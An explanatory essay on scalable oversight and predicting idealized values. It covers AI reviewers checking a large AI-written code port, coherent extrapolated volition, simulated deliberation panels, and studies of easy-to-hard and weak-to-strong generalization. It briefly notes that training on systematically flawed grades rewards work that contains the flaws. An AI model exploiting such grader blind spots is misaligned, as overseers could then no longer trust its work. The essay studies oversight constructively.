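# From Easy Tasks to Deep Reflection: What Generalization Experiments Say About Predicting Idealized Values

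## Two problems of trusting answers nobody can check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisors cannot reliably judge, and the term also covers proposed methods for solving it. Value prediction means working out what a person or group would endorse after a specified process of reflection, such as a month of reading and argument. Work on scalable oversight belongs to machine learning, while interest in value prediction comes from moral philosophy and from proposals about what a very capable AI system should aim at. In both cases, someone relies on an answer that nobody can check, hoping that good performance on checkable answers carries over to it.

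### Supervising work that is too large or too hard to judge

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that the job would have taken a small team a full year working in the usual way. Dozens of copies of the AI model Claude did it in 11 days under his supervision. (Claude's developer, Anthropic, owns Bun and employs Sumner.) At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added more than a million lines.

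No engineer can carefully read that much code, so Sumner relied on other checks. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each stating something the program must do, and he could run the same suite on the new version. He also had separate copies of Claude review every change. Each copy saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One caught a passage that handed a block of memory to another piece of software to close later, then released the block immediately. The other software would have kept using memory that had already been released. The faulty passage compiled without errors and looked plausible.

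The test suite made this case fairly easy to check, because it could show whether the new program behaved like the old one wherever someone had written a test. No such suite exists for deciding whether the next generation of an AI model is safe to release, since nobody can release a possibly dangerous model just to see what happens. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call work like this hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good result and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Averaging the grades of many people could remove random errors, but when all the graders miss the same kind of mistake, training on their grades favours work that contains it.

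Developers train a model like Claude in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and most of its knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that the model, for instance, answers questions or follows a house style. An example may carry a label, which is the answer or grade a supervisor gives it. The ground truth is the correct answer used to score a prediction. A label can differ from the ground truth, for example if a grader passes a faulty proof. Distribution shift is the difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets in use, as when a model that learned on short programs has to work on long ones.

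Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fine-tuning chatbots, has people grade a model's outputs and trains the model to produce outputs that earn higher grades. Jan Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team working on aligning superhuman systems, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that this method would not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He described scalable oversight as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. Sumner's use of copies of Claude as reviewers is an everyday example.

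One way to train a model for work that people cannot grade is to help the supervisor. Another is to train the model on something people can grade and rely on generalization, meaning its performance on cases unlike those it learned from. Bowkis and colleagues call the gradable task a training proxy and the task that matters the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and a model that got good at the proxy might have learned a lot about what drives model behaviour. But if people cannot evaluate performance on the true task, they cannot directly measure whether the skill carried over. They need either a theory of generalization good enough to predict the outcome or a better way of judging the true task.

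### Idealized values as a target for AI

Value prediction begins with a doubt about people's stated wishes. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used this story to distinguish a person's decision from what he called the person's volition. He then proposed that a superhuman AI should start from the volition of humankind as a whole, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to being the people we would like to be, and had done more of our growing up together.

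The clause about knowing more covers the case of Fred and the boxes. Thinking faster covers the plan Fred would drop for a simpler one if he had another week to consider it. Being more the person he wishes he were covers a case in which Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred in him he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together is there because people form their views in company, which an extrapolation of someone thinking alone would miss. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree and leaves options open elsewhere.

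Yudkowsky saw that such extrapolations become less reliable the further they go. He used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought friends should not go beyond a short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He allowed an AI to go further on the condition that, as distance grows, the case for acting weakens much faster than the case for holding back. A young system that finds the outcome too chaotic to predict should also stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

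Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, lists three ways to extrapolate one person: more factual knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. It also advises against giving this goal to the first advanced AI, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden.

Philosophers had the core of the idea much earlier. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace it from Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a man's good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him, through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. One problem with the simple version is that someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the screening times, but a fully informed version of that person would already know them and so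 would have no desire to look them up. Several philosophers therefore asked what the informed version would advise the actual person to want, which is why such views are called "ideal-adviser theories". Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish these theories from Yudkowsky's project. An ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for a person, so it must give a clear answer in every case, whereas extrapolation by an AI is a way of finding out what is good for the person with reasonable accuracy. There are well-known objections to the philosophical theories, for instance that the idealized person might give different advice at different times, and some of these may also apply to Yudkowsky's project.

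Yudkowsky left the machinery blank. The AI takes in what it knows about Fred's mind, does "something complicated", and produces an estimate of his volition. Language models supplied a first candidate for the complicated part. On 10 March 2023 Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested training them on records of real deliberation, in four steps:

1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about abortion.
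2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them with the facts, and record the discussions and the decisions.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions.
4. For a new question, let several copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

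Simulating people is meant to save money. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI system in wide use may face millions of value questions. He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that would let a user dispute the answer and immediately start a simulated panel. He proposed the simulation as a cheap approximation to democratic decisions and wanted real people to stay involved in the important ones. Smaller projects related to this idea now exist. In 2026, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public platform where AI representatives deliberate for people, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*.

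Leike also said that the most direct test of the simulation, and the most expensive, is whether a simulated panel reaches the same decision as a real one. He wanted real people to keep checking some of the results so that the model's generalization did not go wrong. Such checks are possible only when the simulated backgrounds belong to actual people who can deliberate.

Leike presented the plan as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it stops well short of that goal. Yudkowsky's target requires simulated people whose views develop, while Leike's model represents people as they are. When their values change, someone has to record new deliberations, so moral progress in the model is as slow as it is among humans. Scott Alexander warns in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025) that the scheme could shackle the whole future to the opinions of a dozen average people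 from 2025. Anyone who shares this worry will want the simulated panel to think longer and know more than any real panel can. But Leike recognized that people tend to change their values as they become better educated and more critical, and he counted making simulated people wiser while keeping their values their own among the hard long-term challenges.

### One person, one question, four depths

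Suppose Ruth, who eats farmed salmon now and then, is asked whether eating farmed fish is wrong. Given a minute to answer, she says no. Given a day, she reads about how farms keep and kill fish and whether fish feel pain, and by evening she thinks it is wrong unless the farm stuns the fish before slaughter. Given a month, she visits a farm, hears good arguments on both sides and talks to people who make their living from the trade. Her answer may change again, or change back. A model could predict each of these answers, and anyone could score the predictions by asking Ruth. Reflection that people can actually carry out, like Ruth's, is checkable reflection.

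A model can also predict what Ruth would conclude after fifty years of reflection with full information, including all there is to know about the minds of fish, the consequences of every way of feeding people, and her own motives. It will produce this prediction as fluently as it did for the earlier cases, but nobody can score it. Waiting would not help much, because although the real Ruth may still be alive in fifty years, she will not have had full information, and the decision that required her considered view will be long past.

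Reflection depth is how far a specified process goes beyond a person's present judgment, in time, information, argument and change in the person. It has no single scale. A weekend with a formidable opponent may take Ruth deeper into the arguments than a month alone with trade magazines. Her four stages are easy to rank only because each goes further than the one before it in every respect. Depth also differs from Yudkowsky's distance, which concerns the result of reflection rather than the process. After fifty years, Ruth might still say that eating farmed fish is fine, but with better reasons. Her reflection would be very deep, even though its result was close to her original view.

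The idealization gap is the distance between the depths of reflection at which people have checked a model's predictions and the depths at which they would rely on them. For Ruth, it extends from a month of ordinary study to fifty years with full information. One could narrow it by running a study that lasts a year, or by relying only on the model's predictions about, say, two years of reflection.

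### Laying one problem over the other

Ruth's case is like a task with a training proxy. People can supervise predictions of her verdict after a month, but they want to predict her verdict after fifty years. Little has been written about this analogy, and no single author proposes the mapping in the table, which is inferred from the two literatures.

| | Scalable oversight | Value prediction |
|---|---|---|
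| Supervisor | The engineer or expert who grades the model's work | Ruth herself, or the members of a real panel, after reflection they can carry out |
| Easy case | A task whose result the supervisor can judge, such as a short function with tests | What Ruth will conclude after a minute, a day or a month |
| Hard case | A task whose result the supervisor cannot judge, such as whether a new model is safe to release | What Ruth would conclude after fifty years with full information |
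| Label | The supervisor's answer or grade | The verdict that Ruth reports |
| Ground truth | Whether the model is in fact safe | What Ruth would in fact endorse at the end of the process |

The row for labels is simplified, because Ruth's verdict after a month can be a label for different things, and two lines of research apply to it. As a label for what she thinks after a month, it is correct provided she reports it honestly. Training a model on such verdicts and then having it predict the fifty-year one is a case of easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trained only on easy, correctly labelled cases is tested on hard ones. But the same verdict can also be treated as Ruth's best guess at the truth about farmed fish, or at what she would think after fifty years, and that guess may be wrong. A model that trains on it is then learning from a supervisor who knows less than the model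 is supposed to work out. Researchers study this situation as weak-to-strong generalization, testing whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels can perform better than that supervisor.

### The argument in four premises

Given the mapping, one can use experiments on language models to argue for trusting the models' predictions about deep reflection. This argument depends on four premises.

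1. **Models supervised on easy or badly labelled cases do well on hard ones.** This is an empirical claim, and researchers can test it on tasks where they know the right answers and withhold them from the model during training.
2. **They do so because supervision elicits knowledge and makes the model follow the truth, not the supervisor.** Elicitation is training that draws out knowledge a model already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. On this account the knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and a few good examples are enough to show the model which of the things it has learned to use.
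3. **Deep reflection stands to shallow reflection as hard stands to easy, with a right answer at the far end.** Ruth's fifty years would then be more of what she did in her month, as a long proof is more of what a student does in a short one, and there would be a fact about where she ends up. Some philosophers' objections to idealized values are objections to this premise.
4. **Success at checked depths is strong enough evidence to act on.** If a model predicts verdicts well after a minute, a day and a month, people may rely on what it predicts for depths that nobody can check.

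Suppose all four are true. Someone who wants to know what Ruth would think after fifty years could then fine-tune a model on the verdicts many people reach in a minute, a day and a month. After confirming that the model predicts new people's verdicts at those depths, they could ask it for Ruth's fifty-year verdict and act on the answer.

The argument would be much weaker without the premise about elicitation. A model might score well on moderately hard cases by imitating its supervisor, because the supervisor is usually right about them. It would then stop succeeding where the supervisor's judgement fails, which for Ruth could be at the end of the month. If training has instead made the model follow the truth, there is reason to expect it to keep succeeding past that point. Pretraining text is full of memoirs, letters and arguments in which people change their minds over years, so a model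 may already have learned a good deal about how views like Ruth's develop. Her early verdicts would then mainly indicate whose development to predict.

The last premise is about acting on the prediction, and how much evidence it requires depends on the action. Ruth would need less evidence to choose dinner based on a model's guess about her future self than a government would need to ban fish farms based on the same kind of guess about millions of people.

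## What models trained on easy cases do on hard ones

The first premise covers training on both easy cases and badly labelled ones. In the easy-case experiments, researchers train a model on easy questions and score it on hard ones, which stand in for questions nobody can answer.

### The supervision gap recovered

Accuracy on hard questions does not show how much the easy training contributed, because the model might have answered many of them correctly without any training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions. One had trained on easy questions, one on hard questions, and one had seen no examples at all. They combined the three accuracies into the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

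SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

An SGR of 0% means that training on easy examples didn't help, and 100% means that it helped as much as training on hard ones. The value exceeds 100% if easy examples work better.

One of their tests gave Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, multiple-choice questions in college-level science, mathematics and computing. The model got 48.3% right with no examples, 53.6% after seeing ten college questions with their answers, and 51.3% after seeing ten third-grade questions with theirs. The SGR for third-grade examples is therefore (51.3 − 48.3) / (53.6 − 48.3), or 57%. Eighth-grade examples brought accuracy to 52.2% and SGR to 74%. With high-school examples, the model reached 53.5%, almost the same as with college ones.

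A model can have a high SGR without being good at the hard task. With high-school examples, Llama-2-70b recovered nearly the whole gap and still got almost half the college questions wrong. The gap was also only 5.3 points, so a one-point error in any of the three accuracies would change the SGR considerably.

### Easy examples for hard exams

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science (part of the MMLU test), yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and mathematical word problems (GSM8k). They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what makes a question hard for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how well smaller language models answer the question.

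They also trained the models in three ways. In-context learning puts up to ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal activity. QLoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. The probes and QLoRA used 160 examples.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In the six main comparisons, which all used Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt, it ranged from 72% for trivia to 100% for one of the school-science measures. The lowest SGR was about 50%, for QLoRA on the word problems. Mixtral-8x7B scored 48.6% on the college questions without examples and between 52.8% and 55.3% with them, whether the examples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college.

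Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The SGR for trivia was 72%, give or take 93 points, so easy training may have had no effect. The estimate for school science split by grade was more precise, at 96%, give or take 10 points.

A control experiment makes the high SGR values less impressive. Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivially simple questions in the same format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. With ten of these in the prompt, Llama-2-70b's accuracy on the college questions rose from 48.8% to 52.7%, compared with 54.0% for high-school examples and 53.6% for college ones. By the SGR formula, the simple questions recovered 81% of the gap. The team reasonably argued that the model was not merely learning the format, because accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, but most of the improvement on this test required no science in the examples.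 The SGR is also informative only when hard examples improve accuracy substantially. On the trivia questions, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, hard examples raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and easy ones by 6.6, which gives an SGR of 6,600%.

Easy data can still be the better choice when hard questions are labeled less accurately. Hase and colleagues found that a probe trained on easy questions could do better on hard college questions than one trained on hard questions if graders mislabeled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Error rates like these are plausible for specialist subjects.

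The team also found that performance began to decline as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, which is why SGR was lower for third-grade examples than for eighth-grade ones. The widest gap they tested was from third grade to college. They warned that the results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions, where no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. They also could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining text, in which case a model might have remembered the answers. They attributed their results to elicitation, but high scores alone cannot establish that.

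### Training a judge instead of a solver

A model trained on easy cases can be used to judge another model's solutions to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The models had worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The judge was a reward model, which scores outputs. Some versions scored each step of a solution and others scored the solution as a whole.

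Sun and colleagues expected a judge to cope with harder problems because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A solver has to get every step right, so one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step ones. Checking a single line of algebra is about as hard in either case. The judge can also make some mistakes. When the solver makes many attempts and some are correct, the judge only has to score the correct ones higher on average.

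Sun and colleagues first used the judge to choose among finished solutions. They sampled many attempts at each problem and compared taking the most common answer with weighting each attempt by the judge's score. Weighting worked better, and its advantage was larger on the hard levels, although the judge had trained only on easy problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, their 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right.

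They then used the judge's scores as rewards for training the solver. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the whole test rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly better than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of a few problems. With a different set of training solutions, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9%.

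The approach also worked for programming, where the judge was trained on introductory exercises. With the judge choosing the best of 16 attempts, a 34-billion-parameter model completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0%, and 3% of competition problems, up from 1%. Judging therefore seems to carry over to harder problems better than solving does, at least where a solution breaks into steps that can be checked separately. But the judge can only help if the solver produces a correct attempt.

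Sun and colleagues chose not to report SGR. Its formula treats the score after training on every level as the maximum, but their models trained on easy problems sometimes scored higher.

### Difficulty as models experience it

Both studies divided questions into two or three broad groups, mostly by what people find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used ten groups and measured difficulty only by how well language models performed. It used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that scored open models on standard tests. Each of its six datasets had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. The datasets covered school science, word problems, competition mathematics, expert knowledge, a mixture of tasks chosen because models struggled with them, and reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries.

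To turn these answers into difficulty scores, they used item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, so that a question counts as hard if even able test-takers miss it. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

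Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% when its ability is 2 units above the difficulty and falls to 12% when it is 2 units below. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models answered which questions correctly.

Refitting the difficulty scores with a random quarter of the models left the order of the questions almost unchanged, and newer models that had not contributed to the scores also did worse on the questions rated harder. Wrong answer keys do not seem to explain the high difficulty ratings. Kordi and colleagues found five in the hardest tenth of the word problems, less than 4% of those questions.

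The researchers divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Training helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit faded as the distance grew. After training on the easiest expert-knowledge questions, the largest model did well on nearby bins but much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. On distant bins, models were sometimes less accurate than before fine-tuning. On the mixture of tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy ones. School science showed almost no transfer in either direction. Word problems showed moderate transfer for Qwen models but hardly any for Llama models.

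The difficulty scores also had little to do with what people find hard. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It ranked in the hardest tenth for models, and both a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got it wrong. A college-level question about classifying an enzyme ranked in the easiest tenth.

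Across the datasets, most correlations between human and model difficulty were weak. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The strongest was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 in the word problems, but −0.08 in competition mathematics. Hase and colleagues found similarly weak correlations in an early version of their paper, where their model-based measure correlated with human measures at no more than 0.14 for school science.

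### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how well training on easy cases transfers to hard ones. But the studies differ in so many ways that their results do not directly contradict each other.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly models straight from pretraining, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Models already trained to follow instructions, 1 to 14 billion parameters |
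| Training | Up to 10 examples in a prompt, or 160 examples with light methods | Five passes through a whole bin, changing all parameters |
| Difficulty | Mostly human measures | Performance of thousands of models |
| Split | Two or three groups | Ten bins |
| Result reported | Share of the benefit of hard training | Change from the model before fine-tuning |

The baseline probably matters a lot. A model straight from pretraining may not answer a question properly until it has seen a few examples. On word problems, Llama-2-70b got 4.8% right without examples and 56.2% with eight. Almost any sensible example helps such a model, so it improves whether the examples are easy or hard. A model that already follows instructions has had this benefit, so further training adds less and can make it worse. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the answers and solutions supplied with the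 competition problems, every model got significantly worse, and they had to replace the solutions with ones written by models.

The two studies also report different quantities. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions before training, 59% after easy training and 58.5% after hard training. Easy training would look like a failure in a chart of changes from the baseline, even though it did better than hard training, which is the comparison Hase and colleagues wanted to make. The other study's results are hard to convert into SGR because Kordi and colleagues left out scores for models tested on the same bin they were trained on, as those models had already seen the answers.

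Human measures of difficulty may also have made transfer look easier. If third-grade questions include some that models find very hard, training on them in effect covers the full range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues gave this as one of their main explanations. It cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also split questions by model difficulty and still got high values. Their accuracies imply an SGR of about 81% for school science, 70% for trivia and over 100% for college and high-school science. They compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, a coarser split than ten bins, but the two groups were still far apart in difficulty.

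Nobody has yet separated these explanations by changing one thing at a time. One way to do so would be to fine-tune the same models on random mixtures of questions, with each set the same size as a single bin. If those models also fell below their baselines, the cause would be the fine-tuning rather than the difficulty of the examples. Kordi and colleagues trained only on single bins, so they could not tell which was responsible. Their finding that training helps more on nearby bins is safer than their finding that it can push models below their baselines, because all the bins in a dataset were the same size and had the same kind of training. It also agrees with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw from eighth grade to third. Nobody has explained why word problems transferred for one family of models and not the other.

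### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers studied the difficulty of training problems in reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison provides no training signal.

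Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared training on the 10% of problems that a model failed most often with training on easy ones. The hard problems produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for the easy ones, and only models trained on hard problems improved meaningfully on a 2025 mathematics competition. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about charts. Training on hard tasks raised scores on two tests by 16.8% and 11.5%, while training on easy tasks lowered them by about 1%. The models trained on easy problems may have stopped learning because they already got nearly all of them right, so these results do not necessarily show that skills learned on easy problems fail to carry over.

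Problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from, because it gets no reward if it never finds a correct solution. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that rewrites such problems in easier forms and raises the difficulty as the model improves. A single batch of attempts may not show whether a problem is too hard, because a model may solve it in one batch and fail in the next. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examines problems that earlier work described as barely learnable and finds that models do improve on them, but at about a third of the normal rate.

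None of this helps a supervisor of ungradable work, who has no way to reward correct answers to hard problems.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from easy to hard more directly in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They had an AI model sort competition problems into five difficulty levels, then used reinforcement learning to train models on one level at a time. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 50% of the hardest test problems both before training and after training on the easiest level. Training on the hardest level instead raised this only to 52.5%, so there was almost no gap to recover. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 22.5% to 32.5% with the easiest training problems and to 47.5% with the hardest, an SGR of 40%. But on another set of hardest-level problems, the smaller model fell from 43.5% to 41.0% after easy training, so the partial transfer may be a fluke.

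How much training helps on new problems depends on how similar their content is to the training problems, as well as on their difficulty. Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 problems with closely related content and tested them on five sets of problems that were progressively less similar to the training set. For the larger model, the benefit of training shrank from 7.25 points on the most similar set to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the least similar set the model did 2.5 points worse than before training. Each set had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point drop amounts to two problems, but the smaller model showed the same steady decline.

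Changing the form of a task can reduce the benefit of training more than making the task harder does. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training models only on small versions of a problem helped them with larger versions. The benefit was close to zero or negative when the problem required the same procedure but came in a different representation.

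### Longer versions of the same problem

Length generalization is performance on inputs longer than any the model trained on, such as adding 100-digit numbers after training on 10-digit ones. The length of a sum is easy to measure, whereas researchers disagree about what makes an exam question hard. The rule for addition never changes, so a model that has learned it should be able to add numbers of any length.

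Models trained on short examples often fail on longer ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) notes that in experiments that train small models from scratch, length generalization appears for some tasks but apparently not for most. How far it extends depends partly on the structure of the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives proofs and experiments for two classes of problem. In one, training on short examples led to nearly perfect accuracy at much greater lengths. In the other, models could handle only a fixed multiple of the training length.

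More training on short examples does not reliably make models better at long ones. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) describes models that got better at handling longer texts for the first 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse, apparently because they had overfitted to the training length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows mathematically that increasing the length of training examples can be exponentially more efficient than increasing their number.

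Training on a related task can help too. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models learned one task from short examples and a related task from longer ones. Learning both together let them do the first task at the longer length, which they could not do after learning it alone.

Another approach is to extend the range in small steps. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small model on correct additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. They then had it solve 17-digit problems, added its answers to the training data without checking them, trained it again and moved on to 18 digits. By repeating this, they got the model to nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without supplying correct answers beyond 16 digits.

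This worked because the model was almost always right about problems one digit longer than those it had already learned. On harder tasks, such as multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze, it made more mistakes, and training on them led to worse ones. Lee and colleagues prevented this by discarding suspicious answers, such as those that were too short or differed from what most other copies of the model gave. They could do this without knowing the right answers, as long as they had some sign that an answer was likely to be wrong.

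### From exam questions to Ruth's verdicts

If these findings carry over to value prediction, a model trained on verdicts people reach in a day or a month should be more reliable about two months of reflection than about fifty years. Its accuracy at a month would not show at what length of reflection its accuracy starts to fall. In the worst case, fine-tuning on short reflection could make predictions about long reflection worse. For example, the model might learn that a month of reading rarely changes anyone's mind about farmed fish, and predict that fifty years would not change Ruth's either. Kordi and colleagues could detect this kind of harm because they had the answers to the hardest questions. Nobody has Ruth's fifty-year verdict, so one could calculate something like SGR for a month of reflection but not for fifty years.

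What is easy for people is also not necessarily easy for models. Reflection depth describes how much reflecting Ruth has to do, which is different from how hard her verdict is to predict. Her one-minute answer might depend on her mood and what she had for lunch, while her answer after a month might follow from arguments that are common in the pretraining text. The deeper verdict would then be easier for the model to predict. It could just as well be harder if Ruth's month depends on a conversation with one particular fish farmer. Where reflection can be checked, researchers could have many models predict people's actual verdicts and use the Rasch model to estimate how hard each verdict is to predict.

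The training method may also matter. Fine-tuning a current chatbot on thousands of short-reflection verdicts would resemble the conditions under which Kordi and colleagues saw models get worse. Putting a few of Ruth's own verdicts in the prompt would be closer to what Hase and colleagues did. A comparison of the two methods should also include the chatbot's predictions without either, since those might be the best.

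The work on length suggests two further ideas, though addition is a poor model of moral reflection. First, researchers with a fixed budget might learn more from a few people who reflect for a year than from thousands who reflect for an hour. Second, they could extend predictions gradually, from one month to two and then to four, training the model on its own predictions along the way. They would need some way to recognize bad predictions before the model trains on them. In an addition problem, an answer with too few digits is a warning sign, but it is much less clear what the warning signs would be in a prediction of Ruth's considered views.

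## What strong models learn from weaker supervisors

The easy-to-hard experiments trained models only on answers that were supposed to be correct. But supervisors of hard work also make mistakes, and the first premise is that strong models do well even when some of their training labels are wrong. Weak-to-strong experiments test this by training a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor.

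### A small model in place of a person

A direct test would need a model that is better than people at some task, and a way to tell when it is right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, moved the problem down a level. The team, which worked at OpenAI and included Leike, had a small language model play the part of the human and a large one play the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

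1. Fine-tune the small model on questions with correct answers, then have it answer a fresh set of questions. This model is the weak supervisor, and its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

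The researchers have the correct answers to a further set of test questions, so they can score all three models. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (Weak-to-strong − Weak) / (Strong ceiling − Weak)

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2, a 2019 model, supervise the much larger Qwen-14B in judging whether proposed answers to science questions were right. GPT-2 scored 64.7%, the student Qwen-14B 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The PGR is therefore (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7), or 46%. A student that matched GPT-2 would have a PGR of 0%, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

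SGR, the measure from the easy-to-hard studies, uses the untrained model as its baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor. A student can therefore have a positive PGR and still perform worse than it did before training, as happened to some chess students with much weaker supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The researchers tested three kinds of task, and the results differed greatly between them.

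The first was a collection of 22 language datasets on science, reading comprehension, common sense and similar subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 20% even with tiny supervisors and huge students, and often above 50% for the largest students.

Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios. The tasks include deciding whether an excuse is valid and whether a judgment of someone's character is correct. The charts don't identify individual datasets, so readers can't pick out these four results, which would be the obvious evidence about value judgments. The open research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. On three of the ETHICS datasets, supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which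 left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap.

In the second task, the models had to find the best move in chess puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then supervised a larger one still. This helped considerably in chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task. Bootstrapping is much like extending predictions of Ruth's views from one month to two and then to four, so the chess result is encouraging for that approach, but the results on the other tasks are not.

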